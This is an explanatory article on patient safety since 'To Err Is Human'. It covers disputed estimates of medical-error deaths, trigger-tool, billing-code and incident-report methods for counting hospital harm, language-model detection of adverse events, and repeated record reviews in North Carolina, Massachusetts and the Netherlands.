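# Patient safety after "To Err Is Human": why preventable hospital harm fell slowly, and what that suggests for AI incident reporting

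## What the 1999 report said and what it set in motion

Patient safety is the branch of medicine and health policy that deals with injuries caused by treatment, such as those from a wrong drug, an infected catheter or an operation on the wrong leg. In the United States it became a field of its own after November 1999, when the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, released *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. It called for errors to be halved within five years, partly by having hospitals report their failures and learn from them. Progress was slower and less even than that. Governments are now writing similar reporting rules for AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm, and hospitals have been trying this approach for a quarter of a century.

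The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) opens with three patients. Betsy Lehman, a health reporter for the Boston Globe, died of an overdose during chemotherapy. Willie King had the wrong leg amputated. Ben Kolb, aged eight, died during minor surgery after a drug mix-up. The committee's central claim was that cases like these come more from badly designed systems than from bad people. If a hospital fires the nurse who picked up the wrong vial, the two look-alike vials are still on the shelf for the next nurse. The committee wrote that staff were still responsible for their actions, but that blaming one person does little to stop someone else from repeating the error.

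*To Err Is Human* recommended that Congress create a Center for Patient Safety, with $30 to $35 million a year at first, to set national goals and track progress toward them. It recommended that every state require hospitals to file standardized reports of adverse events that ended in death or serious harm. It also called for voluntary, confidential systems for reporting the much larger number of less serious events, which might reveal a weakness before it hurt anyone badly. The report warned that "Collecting reports and not doing anything with the information serves no useful purpose." It recommended keeping the mandatory and voluntary systems separate because mandatory reporting holds hospitals publicly accountable and may lead to fines, while voluntary reporting depends on staff feeling safe enough to speak. To help staff feel safe, it recommended that Congress protect reports of less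 serious events from use in lawsuits.

*To Err Is Human* called for at least a 50 percent reduction in errors over five years and said that expecting less would be irresponsible. But nobody was counting errors nationally, so there was no baseline for measuring the reduction.

### Errors, near misses and adverse events

Suppose a nurse sets a patient's morphine pump to ten times the prescribed dose after a hip operation. This is an error whether or not it harms the patient. The committee's definition, borrowed from the psychologist James Reason, covers both carrying out a good plan incorrectly and choosing the wrong plan. If a colleague notices the dose before the pump starts, or the patient receives the drug and happens to tolerate it, the error is a near miss, meaning it could have caused harm but did not.

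If her breathing slows and the staff reverse the overdose with naloxone, an antidote to morphine, she has suffered an adverse event, meaning an injury caused by medical care rather than by her illness, even if she is fine by morning. It is a preventable adverse event because a correct setting would have avoided it. If the dose had been right and her breathing had slowed because of a sensitivity that no one could have known about, it would still be an adverse event, but not a preventable one.

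Studies differ in how severe an injury must be to count. The two studies behind the death figures counted only injuries that lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient with a disability at discharge. They would probably not have counted an episode of slowed breathing that naloxone reversed in ten minutes.

### Where 44,000 to 98,000 came from

The committee collected no data of its own. Parsi (2004) pointed out in *To Err is Human* that people often cite the report as a study, when it is a policy document that extrapolates from two earlier studies. In both, reviewers read samples of patients' records and judged whether care had caused an injury. The Harvard Medical Practice Study used 30,121 records from New York hospitals in 1984, and a later study used about 15,000 from Utah and Colorado in 1992.

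The extrapolation starts with the 33.6 million admissions to US hospitals in 1997 and multiplies that number by a series of factors. *To Err Is Human* gives all the inputs in its second chapter but does not show the full calculation.

| Step | New York | Utah and Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| US admissions, 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Share with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Adverse events nationally | about 1,243,000 | about 974,000 |
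| Share of adverse events ending in death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Deaths after an adverse event | about 169,000 | about 64,000 |
| Share of adverse events that were preventable | 58% | 53% |
| Product | about 98,000 | about 34,000 |
| Figure the committee printed | 98,000 | 44,000 |

The New York column reproduces the published estimate, but the Utah and Colorado column falls 10,000 short. The most likely explanation is that the committee used a different last step there. In those two states, 8.8 percent of *negligent* adverse events ended in death, and using that rate instead of 6.6 percent gives about 45,000 deaths. Assuming that about 70 percent of the fatal events were preventable gives a similar figure. The surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2016) reports that re-analyses of the two studies put that share between 54 and 69.6 percent. Either way, a reader cannot recover the lower bound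 from the published inputs.

Sox and Woloshin made the same complaint in *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000). They went back to the cited papers and confirmed that 2.9 to 3.7 percent of admissions involved an adverse event. The claim that about half of these were preventable had weaker support, because the original studies had not defined preventability and nobody had formally tested whether reviewers judged it reliably. They could not confirm the death count at all. Sox, who agreed with the report's general thrust, told Relias Media in *Doubt cast on numbers quoted in IOM report* that an organization publishing numbers this inflammatory has an absolute obligation to show how it got them.

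In a passage that Parsi quotes, Troyen Brennan, one of the New York investigators, wrote that neither study had asked its reviewers whether errors caused the injuries, and that there was no evidence such judgements could be made reliably.

### Why nobody agrees on the deaths

Later estimates were both lower and higher. Claims Journal (2017) cites an extrapolation from British hospital data to 25,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, along with a reply from Kevin Kavanagh and coauthors that a nationalized health service is no guide to American hospitals. *A new, evidence-based estimate of patient harms associated with hospital care* (James, 2013) averaged four record reviews to reach an estimate of at least 210,000. Other published claims, which Skeptical Scalpel disputes, run to 250,000 and 440,000. The high figures rest on very few deaths. One of their main sources, a federal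 review of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, found 12 deaths among 838 hospital stays and described no method for deciding whether the preventable injury had caused the death.

A bigger disagreement than the one over sample size concerns patients who were already dying. Clement McDonald and two colleagues at the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana objected in 2000 that hospital patients, unlike most people who get into a car, face a high risk of death before anything goes wrong. *IOM error report called exaggerated, inaccurate* quotes McDonald's demand that this baseline risk be "factored out" first. McDonald and his colleagues estimated it using the death rate among all patients whose records the New York study had flagged for closer review.

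Lucian Leape, a Harvard investigator on the New York study and a member of the Institute's committee, answered them in *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated* (2000). He explained that the flags were signs that something might already have gone wrong, such as an unplanned return to surgery, and that one of the flags was death itself. A comparison group that includes patients because they died will have a high death rate, so it cannot show how many would have died anyway. This objection to McDonald's control group seems right, but it doesn't answer his question of how many would have died without the error. Leape's evidence on that was his own review of the negligent deaths, in 86 percent of which he thought the error was a major factor and not just the final contribution to a very sick patient's death. Those data were unpublished, and he conceded that reviewers who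 know a patient died tend to find a cause.

Estimates of preventable deaths also depend on what "preventable" means. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had doctors re-review 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. According to Leape (2001), *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, they found that about 6 percent of the patients would have survived with optimal care, but only 0.5 percent would have lived another three months in good condition. Leape criticized the study as small, unrepresentative and statistically dubious, and he thought the three-month test was unethical because an error matters however long the patient had left. He also noted that 6 percent was close to the 8 percent found in New York.

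Other researchers set a different threshold for preventability. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, called a death in an English hospital avoidable if reviewers put the chance of avoiding it at 50 percent or more. Individual cases can also be hard to judge. Skeptical Scalpel describes a 39-year-old woman who leaked bile after gallbladder surgery and spent four days under observation. Reviewers working from a short summary ruled that her injury was preventable, but he and other surgeons argue that this depends on which duct leaked.

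Death counts are therefore a poor measure of progress. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) found published estimates ranging from 0.1 to 0.7 percent of admissions. Applied to 1997 admissions, those rates give an annual toll of 34,000 to 235,000. Halving deaths, which was the committee's goal, would not be detectable within a sevenfold range. The Doctors Company's *Institute of Medicine Report* (2000) made the point jokingly: if data from New York in 1984 imply 98,000 deaths and data from Utah and Colorado in 1992 imply 44,000, it is just as plausible to conclude that deaths had fallen by 55 percent before the report came out. The company sells malpractice insurance and had reasons to dislike the report, but its point is fair.

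None of this shows that the problem was small. Bates and Singh, in *Two Decades Since To Err Is Human* (2018), call some of the methods questionable but report that many experts put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Because the estimates are disputed, anyone who wants to know whether hospitals became safer has to look at injuries, counted the same way each time. Leape considered the whole argument a diversion: "We do not make hospitals safer by counting bodies."

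### Learning from failure, step by step

He wanted instead to find the causes of errors and fix them, and the report takes this approach throughout. One name for this method is reactive learning, which means letting failures happen, investigating them, and removing their causes.

1. The event: the patient gets ten times her dose and needs naloxone.
2. The report: the nurse, or someone else on the ward, files an account of it.
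3. The investigation: a team asks how the error was possible, and finds that the pump accepts any number without a warning.
4. The fix: the hospital sets an upper limit on the pump.
5. The spread: other hospitals with the same pump hear about it and do the same.

Each step depends on the one before, and a failure at any step leaves the next patient at risk. The chain has worked for concentrated potassium chloride, which is lethal if injected undiluted. Hospitals used to keep it on the shelves of ordinary wards. *Five Years After To Err Is Human* (Leape and Berwick, 2005) reports that fewer patients died from accidental injections after hospitals moved it away. But the committee knew that the second step was weak. It cited a hospital where staff had filed reports for only three of 54 patients injured by drugs.

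Hospitals seemed well suited to learning from failures because they had many of them and could recover from most. The two record studies imply about a million adverse events a year in the United States, not counting near misses, and more than half of the injuries in each study were minor and temporary. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) later pooled eight studies with 74,485 records and similarly found that 56.3 percent of the patients harmed had no disability or a minor one, while 7.4 percent of adverse events were lethal. Since most failures were survivable for both patient and hospital, hospitals had far more chances to learn than an industry whose typical failure destroys the plant.

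### What was built, and the first grades

Congress opened hearings within two weeks of the report, and from 2001 it gave $50 million a year to patient safety research. By about 2010 much of the committee's plan existed in some form. In 1999 at least twenty states already required hospitals to report serious events. The National Quality Forum, a public-private standards body, drew up a common list of such events in 2002, and states such as Pennsylvania passed stricter laws. Congress never created the plan's nationwide mandatory reporting system. Its Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 instead let hospitals voluntarily share confidential reports with new Patient Safety Organizations. England set up a National Patient Safety Agency, which collected incident reports from across the National Health Service. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made eleven safe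 practices compulsory in 2003, including checks on patient identity and the site of surgery. In 2008 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, stopped paying for certain hospital-acquired conditions, such as pressure ulcers and injuries from falls.

Leape and Berwick assessed progress before half of this was in place. Donald Berwick ran the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which trained hospitals in safety work, so both men were judging a movement they had helped to start. They thought the report had changed how doctors and managers talked about error, and that all hospitals had adopted some new practices. But they found the overall effect hard to see in national statistics and called progress "frustratingly slow". They blamed the complexity of modern care, doctors' attachment to their autonomy and fear of lawsuits, hospital boards with other priorities, and a payment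 system that let hospitals bill for treating the injuries they caused.

Their evidence for optimism was a table of results from individual hospitals, such as a 95 percent drop in central-line infections (bloodstream infections from a catheter in a large vein). Several of these results came from private letters, and few large controlled studies supported them. On that basis, they expected electronic records, team training and the spread of proven practices to bring dramatic advances within five years. They also misremembered the original target as a 90 percent reduction, which suggests that the target had little influence on anyone's work.

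Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, gave the same effort a C+ in 2004 and a B− in his ten-year review, published in 2010. In the review, he listed the limited ability to measure progress among the main obstacles.

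## Three ways of counting harm, tried on the same patients

Ten years after *To Err Is Human*, an American hospital had three main ways to count the patients it injured. It could count the incident reports that staff filed, run software over its billing records, or have nurses and doctors read a sample of charts. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared all three on the same 795 admissions. The incident reports contained 4 adverse events, the billing software flagged 35, and the chart readers found 354.

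### Reading charts for clues

The chart readers used the Global Trigger Tool. Berwick's Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed it in 2003 as a quicker version of the record review in the Harvard study. A trigger is a clue that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug, or a dose of naloxone. The standard list has 53 triggers, grouped into modules for general care, medication, surgery, intensive care, childbirth and the emergency department.

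*IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) describes the procedure. Twice a month, the hospital randomly selects ten records of adults who stayed at least 24 hours. Two reviewers, usually nurses, search each record for triggers and, when they find one, read further to see whether care injured the patient. A doctor who has not read the record then confirms or rejects each injury they report and decides how severe it was.

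Reviewers get 20 minutes per chart. In *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool*, Resar explained that the limit keeps them from reading thick charts from first page to last, so they can review enough charts for a sample. A trigger is not proof of harm, so a blood sugar of 50 counts only if the patient had symptoms. Resar estimated that a fifth of harm has no trigger, and reviewers find some of it by "just plain luck while paging through the chart".

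The tool rates severity from E to I. E is temporary harm that needed treatment, F is temporary harm that led to or lengthened a hospital stay, G is permanent harm, H is harm that required an intervention to keep the patient alive, and I is death. The tool ignores categories A to D, which cover errors that hurt nobody. The woman who received ten times her dose of morphine would probably be an E, although a doctor who thought the naloxone had saved her life might choose H.

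The tool counts only harm from treatment that patients received. It includes a brain bleed after a patient takes an anticoagulant, but not a stroke that happened because nobody treated the patient's high blood pressure. Reviewers also do not judge whether an injury was preventable. Griffin and Resar argue that an unpreventable injury may be "only an innovation away from being preventable", and that a definition that changed with medical knowledge would make the rate meaningless over time. That is a good reason if the aim is to track one hospital, but it means that a trigger-tool rate is not a rate of mistakes.

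### Searching the billing codes

The Patient Safety Indicators can be calculated without opening a patient's chart. After a patient leaves, hospital coders turn the record into diagnosis and procedure codes, mainly for billing. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research body, designed the indicators to identify complications from those codes. *Are We Getting Better at Measuring Patient Safety?*, published on PSNet, the agency's patient safety website, notes that the data are attractive because they already exist, cost little and cover very large numbers of patients.

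Each indicator divides the number of patients with the code for a complication by the number who were at risk of it. Exclusion rules remove patients whose code probably reflects their illness rather than their care. *The definition of postoperative PSIs* lists the rules for an indicator that covers kidney failure and diabetic crises after surgery. These rules exclude patients who needed dialysis on or before the day of their first operation, patients with kidney failure whose main diagnosis was a heart rhythm disorder or a haemorrhage, and patients with a diabetic crisis whose main diagnosis was diabetes. The exclusions also change. AHRQ's *Log of ICD-9-CM and DRG Coding Updates and Revisions* (2012) records new codes for low blood counts after chemotherapy, which excluded more patients from the indicator for deaths among people with low-risk conditions.

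These rules limit false alarms, but software can find an injury only if a doctor wrote it down, a coder entered it and an indicator exists for it. The indicators would probably miss the morphine patient unless someone coded her as having respiratory failure. Payment also affects coding. If a hospital starts documenting complications more fully because it is paid more for sicker patients, its indicators get worse while its patients fare the same. A pressure ulcer that developed in a nursing home looks the same in the data as one that developed on the ward, unless the coder marks it as present on admission.

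### What staff choose to report

An incident report exists only if someone decides to write it. *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy* (Sharek, 2012) puts 2 to 8 percent of adverse events in hospital reporting systems. Reports take time, many staff expect punishment to follow, and doctors file far fewer than nurses. Staff mostly report near misses and disasters, and little of the ordinary harm in between.

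This makes the number of reports hard to interpret. Suppose a ward injures 100 patients in a year and staff report four of the injuries. The next year a new manager thanks people for reporting and acts on what they write. Injuries fall to 80 and staff report 12 of them, so reports have tripled even though the ward has become safer. A drop in reports can just as easily mean that staff are overworked or frightened.

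Reports are nearly useless for counting injuries, but they are useful for finding causes because they hold information that charts and bills lack. A chart reader can see that the patient needed naloxone, but perhaps only the nurse at the bedside knows that the pump accepted the dose without a warning. If a colleague catches a wrong pump setting in time, neither the chart nor the bill may mention it.

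### The same 795 admissions

Classen and colleagues randomly sampled the records of adults admitted in October 2004 to three large American teaching hospitals, one each in the West, the Midwest and the Northeast. They chose these hospitals for their strong safety programmes, which included programmes to encourage reporting. The same four non-physician reviewers and two doctors applied the trigger tool at all three hospitals.

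| Adverse events | Trigger tool | Patient Safety Indicators | Incident reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 161 | 13 | 0 | 174 |
| Hospital B | 92 | 13 | 3 | 108 |
| Hospital C | 101 | 9 | 1 | 111 |
| **All three hospitals** | **354** | **35** | **4** | **393** |
| E: temporary harm, treated | 204 | 23 | 0 | 227 |
| F: hospital stay caused or lengthened | 124 | 7 | 2 | 133 |
| G: permanent harm | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
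| H: life-saving intervention | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| I: death | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The managers of hospital A could have announced 0, 13 or 161 injuries among the same patients, depending on which of three methods used by American hospitals they chose. Ranked by incident reports, hospital A would have looked the safest of the three hospitals and hospital B the most dangerous, although the trigger tool found the most injuries at A and the fewest at B. Part of the difference in trigger tool counts may come from how many records each hospital contributed. The combined rates were fairly close, at 43 to 56 adverse events per 100 admissions. A third of all admissions in the sample included at least one adverse event.

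The columns add up to the totals, so on the printed figures no two methods found the same event. This is odd, especially for the deaths. Either the chart readers missed four of the eight fatal events, which the billing codes caught, or the researchers credited each event to only one method. The article does not explain which. The total of 393 also includes only events that at least one method found, so the trigger tool's 90 percent share is partly measured against its own findings.

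Hospital A provided a better test because a separate team led by doctors reviewed all the sampled patients' records, including their earlier health records. The researchers compared each method's results with that team's findings. They calculated sensitivity, the share of injured patients a method identifies, and specificity, the share of uninjured patients it correctly does not flag.

| Method, hospital A | Sensitivity | Specificity |
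|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 94.9% | 100% |
| Utah/Missouri codes | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Incident reports | 0% | 100% |

The Utah/Missouri classification also works from billing codes but uses many more of them. It picked up nearly half of the injured patients and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. The Patient Safety Indicators therefore did poorly partly by design, because a short list with strict exclusions produces few false alarms but misses almost all injured patients. The zero for incident reports is harder to excuse, since the hospital had put money and effort into getting staff to report.

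The "ten times" in the article's title matches the ratio of events found by the trigger tool to events found by billing codes, 354 to 35. It also roughly matches the gap between this study, in which a third of patients suffered harm, and the older record reviews, in which about 3 or 4 percent did. But hospitals had not become ten times more dangerous, because the older studies set a higher bar for injury. Without category E, which covers 227 of the 393 events, this study's rate falls to about 21 events per 100 admissions. Some of the remaining gap comes from counting several events for one patient, and Classen and colleagues suggest that hospital patients had also become sicker.

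The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which created the trigger tool, paid for part of the study, and every author had ties to the institute. This is a reason to treat the 94.9 percent figure with caution. There is less reason to doubt that reporting systems miss most harm, because federal auditors reached a similar conclusion from Medicare patients' records.

### Two teams, one chart

Sharek, Parry and colleagues (2011), in *Performance Characteristics of a Methodology to Quantify Adverse Events over Time*, tested the trigger tool with less expert reviewers. The charts came from ten randomly chosen hospitals in North Carolina, in the same project that produced *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (2010), which tracked harm in the state. The researchers planned to review ten records per hospital in every quarter from 2002 to 2007, or 2,400 in all. Each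 hospital's own staff formed one review team, and a research contractor hired an outside team to read the same charts.

Sharek and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers with kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 for whether harm had occurred, how many events there were and how severe they were, a level statisticians usually call moderate. Experienced users of the tool then re-read a tenth of the charts. Compared with their readings, hospital staff had a sensitivity of 49 percent and a specificity of 94 percent, while outside reviewers had 34 and 93 percent. Hospital staff were evidently not lenient toward their own colleagues.

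Suppose care injured 30 of 100 patients. At those rates, the hospital's own team would correctly flag about 15 of them and wrongly flag about four others, for a total of about 19. The outside team would flag about 15 in total from the same charts. Switching from the hospital's team to the outside team would lower the measured harm rate by about a fifth, even if care stayed the same.

Sharek and colleagues concluded that the tool was suitable for tracking local and national rates. That holds if reviewers miss the same share of harm every year, which is why the manual advises hospitals to keep their teams stable. Sharek called the tool's reliability excellent in his 2012 article, but his kappa values do not support that. The 95 percent sensitivity at hospital A is best read as what practised reviewers can achieve, and a third to a half as what a hospital should expect from ordinary ones.

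The differences between studies are far larger. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) pooled 54 studies from 26 countries, covering 194,470 admissions. Rates ranged from 2.5 to 140 adverse events per 100 admissions. The average was 30, but the researchers calculated that a new study could plausibly find anywhere from 5.4 to 164.7. Studies with experienced reviewers averaged 40.9, against 12.4 for studies with inexperienced ones. Rates were also higher in studies whose patients averaged over 70 years old and in studies that widened the definition of harm.

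Such features explain only part of the spread, and many studies did not report them. Two Swiss studies in the pool, both of internal medicine wards in academic hospitals, found 140 and 72 events per 100 admissions, although the second study's patients were older. Estimates of the share of injuries that were preventable ranged from 7 to 93 percent, which supports the decision to leave preventability out of the tool.

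Small changes in the review instructions can affect the count as much as differences between patients. *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events*, a pilot study from 2025, tried two versions of a two-step chart review on two similar groups of 100 patients. Reviewers using one version typically spent 19 minutes on a chart and found one adverse event, while those using the other typically spent 29 minutes and found 30. *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico Using the Institute for Healthcare Improvement* (Gutierrez‐Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2026) found 53 events per 100 admissions in three Mexican hospitals, close to the 49 in the American comparison. But one doctor carried out both stages of the review, and he counted harm only when the notes documented it, even if the triggers strongly suggested it. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that care was equally safe.

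The tool looks better when a whole country uses it the same way. Norway and Sweden made trigger reviews routine in all their hospitals, and a study of about 30,000 admissions across the two countries found 15.2 events per 100 admissions in Norway and 16.8 in Sweden.

### What the codes showed from 1998 to 2007

Billing codes have the advantage of going back years and covering the whole country. PSNet's *Is patient safety improving?* summarizes a study that applied 20 Patient Safety Indicators to 69 million hospital stays between 1998 and 2007. Seven indicators rose, seven fell and six did not change.

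The indicators that rose included blood clots after surgery, by 8.9 percent a year, sepsis after surgery, by 7.2 percent, and pressure ulcers, by 3.1 percent. The indicators for injuries to newborns during birth, hip fractures after surgery and lungs punctured during treatment fell. Birth injuries fell by 17.8 percent a year, which over nine years would leave about a sixth of the original rate. It is hard to believe that obstetric care improved that fast, and a change in coding seems a likelier explanation for at least part of the drop.

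A method that misses most harm can still show a trend. If codes caught the same 6 percent of injuries every year, a doubling in the codes would mean a doubling in injuries. But the share they catch can change. Surgeons who scan more legs find more clots, and a hospital that trains its coders records more sepsis. The codes alone cannot distinguish these changes from a real increase in harm. The even split therefore does not show that care stayed the same, but it is modest evidence against improvement across the board. If injuries of every kind had halved, coding would have had to change a great deal to produce seven increases.

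The direction of the trend also depends on the years studied. Tedesco, Moghavem and colleagues (2021), in *Improvement in Patient Safety May Precede Policy Changes*, followed the indicators from 2000 to 2013 and concluded that safety had improved, possibly before the payment reforms meant to improve it.

### Software that reads the notes

Each trigger-tool reviewer can read twenty charts a month in less than seven hours. That sample is enough to estimate the rate of harm over time, but it leaves almost every injured patient unidentified. In 2011, Classen and colleagues hoped that electronic records would allow software to read every chart.

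Triggers often raise false alarms. *Active surveillance of adverse drug events in hospitalized patients*, a 2025 study of people with high blood pressure in the lungs, tested 24 triggers for drug reactions. Only 30 percent of the alerts were real, which the researchers considered a good result because earlier studies ranged from 10 to 40 percent. Swelling set off 51 alerts, of which five were drug reactions. The disease itself often causes heart failure, which causes swelling.

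Language models can use the surrounding text to interpret a clue, and some results are impressive. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) used a model at Stanford's hospitals to identify patients with an infection at the site of their surgery. It caught every infection and cut manual screening work by 66 percent, but its specificity was 69.4 percent, so it wrongly flagged about three in ten patients who had no infection. The model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

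When a harm is rare, most of a model's alerts can be false even if its specificity is high. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison in which a model had about 95 percent sensitivity and 94 percent specificity, but only about 15 percent of its alerts were correct. This would happen if roughly 11 in every 1,000 hospital encounters involved the harm. The model would catch 10 of the 11 and wrongly flag about 59 of the other 989. The review recommends using such output to decide which charts a person should read, much as nurses use triggers now.

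Results also depend on what researchers ask a model to do. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which GPT-4 scored 0.92 out of 1 at finding mentions of drug reactions in text, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The oncology review reports scores of only 0.56 to 0.59 on a similar measure when models from the same family had to determine which reactions to immune therapy each patient had suffered, using cancer patients' notes at two hospitals. All of these systems look for one kind of harm, such as infections or drug reactions, while a nurse using the trigger tool looks for any kind.

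## Record reviews repeated over the years

Few researchers have used the same method to review hospital records from several years, because each round means paying nurses and doctors to read thousands of charts. The few repeated reviews found less improvement than the reformers of 1999 had hoped for, but they could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

### North Carolina, 2002 to 2007

The best-known American series is *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care*, by Christopher Landrigan and colleagues. They chose hospitals for their safety activities, as Shojania and Thomas noted in *Trends in adverse events over time*, so improvement seemed likely there. They drew the final ten at random from within one state.

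Sharek and colleagues tested the accuracy of the hospital and outside nurses, who read 2,341 charts in all. Two doctors independently judged each suspected harm. The nurses read the charts from 2002 and 2007 in random order. If they had read them in date order, a reviewer who became stricter during the project would have found more harm in the later years, which could have hidden any improvement.

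The hospitals' own nurses found 588 harms, or 25.1 per 100 admissions. Landrigan and colleagues then estimated the yearly change in the rate of harm per day in hospital, adjusting for differences between patients. The hospital teams' yearly ratio was 0.99, where 1 means no change, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.04. The ratio applies every year, so the change over six years is the ratio raised to the sixth power, which has a wider interval.

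| Trend | Yearly ratio (interval) | Implied change over six years |
|---|---|---|
| All harm, hospital reviewers | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) | 6% fall (31% fall to 27% rise) |
| All harm, outside reviewers | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) | 11% fall (35% fall to 27% rise) |
| Preventable harm, outside reviewers | 0.92 (0.85 to 1.00) | 39% fall (62% fall to no change) |

*To Err Is Human* called for halving errors in five years. Halving harm in that time would take a yearly ratio of about 0.87. The results for all harm rule that out, but they are consistent with a fall of almost a third, which would have been a considerable success. Preventable harm is closer to what the Institute's committee wanted to halve, and the outside team's interval for it extends down to 0.85, which just includes the committee's target.

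The outside team's result may also be due to chance. The hospital teams, which reviewed records more accurately, found no significant change in preventable harm, and with four trends to test, one result at p = 0.06 is not surprising. Landrigan and colleagues' conclusion that there was "little evidence of widespread improvement" is fair. Shojania and Thomas went further than the confidence intervals justify when they wrote that sustained attention to safety had failed to produce widespread reductions in harm.

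Measuring harm per day in hospital also affects the trend. If stays become shorter and each admission carries the same risk, the daily rate rises because the same number of injuries is spread over fewer days. In the Dutch hospitals studied in *Changes in adverse event rates in hospitals over time* (Baines, Langelaan and colleagues, 2013), the share of patients with an adverse event rose by half between 2004 and 2008, while events per 1,000 days rose by three quarters.

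### A quarter of patients, in 2008 and in 2018

The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice reviewed the records of a national sample of Medicare patients. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* reports that care harmed 27 percent of patients in the 2008 sample and 25 percent in the October 2018 sample. Both figures include temporary harm. Reviewers thought better care could have prevented 43 percent of the 2018 harm events.

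The Inspector General warns against comparing the two percentages directly, because both the method and the Medicare population changed in between. The difference is also within the margin of error, which is about three points either way for the first review's 27 percent, based on 838 hospital stays. The two reviews therefore show no sign of a large fall in harm to older patients over a decade that included most of the big American safety programmes. But a drop of a fifth, from 27 to about 22 percent, would have been hard to distinguish from chance and changes in method.

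*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar total for Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses and doctors used triggers to review 2,809 randomly chosen admissions to 11 hospitals. They found 978 adverse events, with at least one in 23.6 percent of admissions. Drug reactions and other medication injuries made up 39 percent of the events, surgery and other procedures 30 percent, nursing-related injuries such as falls and pressure ulcers 15 percent, and infections 12 percent.

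The doctors considered 222 of the 978 events preventable. In 6.8 percent of admissions the patient suffered at least one preventable event, and in 1.0 percent a preventable event that was serious or worse. Seven patients died from adverse events, and the doctors thought one of those deaths was preventable.

Two American reviews of patients treated in 2018 found that care harmed about a quarter of them, but reviewers judged 43 percent of the events preventable in one and 23 percent in the other. The review with the higher figure covered Medicare patients, who were mostly older, which may explain some of the gap. Much of it is probably due to reviewers understanding "preventable" differently.

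Adverse event rates were 40 percent higher in the larger Massachusetts hospitals than in the smaller ones (Agarwala, 2023, *Summary of "The Safety of Inpatient Health Care"*). Canadian reviews have also found higher rates in teaching hospitals, which *Identifying adverse events* (Shojania and Marang-van de Mheen, 2020) attributes to sicker patients and to the larger number of clinicians who write in each record. The higher rates in Massachusetts therefore do not mean that the larger hospitals were more careless.

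### Why 23.6 percent is not six times 3.7

The Massachusetts figure is about six times the 3.7 percent that the Harvard study found in New York in 1984, but this does not show that hospital care became six times as dangerous in 34 years. The Harvard study used a stricter test, counting only injuries that led to a longer stay or a disability at discharge, while two thirds of the Massachusetts events fell below the Massachusetts study's own threshold for serious harm.

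Comparing the two studies gives opposite results depending on which Massachusetts figure is used. By the Harvard study's figures, roughly 2 percent of the 1984 patients suffered a preventable injury. The Massachusetts figure for all preventable injuries in 2018 was 6.8 percent, which would mean that preventable harm had tripled, while the figure for serious ones was 1.0 percent, which would mean that it had halved. The second comparison is slightly fairer because the Harvard threshold also excluded mild harm, but "serious" in 2018 and "disabled at discharge" in 1984 are different criteria. Patients, treatments and record-keeping had also changed, and the hospitals were in different states.

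European reviews show how much of the gap between studies comes from how they define an adverse event. Dutch researchers used a threshold like Harvard's and found adverse events in 4 to 6 percent of admissions between 2004 and 2012. Trigger reviews in Norway and Sweden found roughly three times as many, though nobody believes care there was three times as dangerous. Baines and colleagues attributed the gap between their Dutch rates and North Carolina's to their stricter method, which took reviewers through 13 questions before they could attribute an injury to care.

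### The Dutch series

The Netherlands has the most useful national series, because researchers there measured harm at the start and end of a national safety programme. They reviewed records from 2004, 2008 and the year to March 2012, at about 20 of the country's 93 hospitals each time. A nurse screened the records, then a doctor used a six-point scale to judge whether care had probably caused an injury and whether better care would probably have prevented it.

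The programme, called Prevent Harm, Work Safely, ran from 2008 to 2012 and offered support to every hospital. Its goal was to halve preventable adverse events, just as the American committee had aimed to halve errors. Hospitals had to set up an accredited safety management system and worked on ten clinical themes, such as surgical wound infections, deteriorating patients, and checking medicines at admission and discharge. The health inspectorate was also pressing hospitals to use surgical checklists.

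Baines, Langelaan and colleagues reported the first three rounds together in *How effective are patient safety initiatives?* (2015). Later rounds covered only patients who had died in hospital, so the table has no rates for all patients after 2012.

| Records from | Records reviewed | Patients with any adverse event | Patients with a preventable adverse event | Hospital deaths judged preventable |
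|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7,926 | 4.0% | 1.9% | 4.1% (1,735) |
| 2008 | 4,023 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 5.5% (1,960) |
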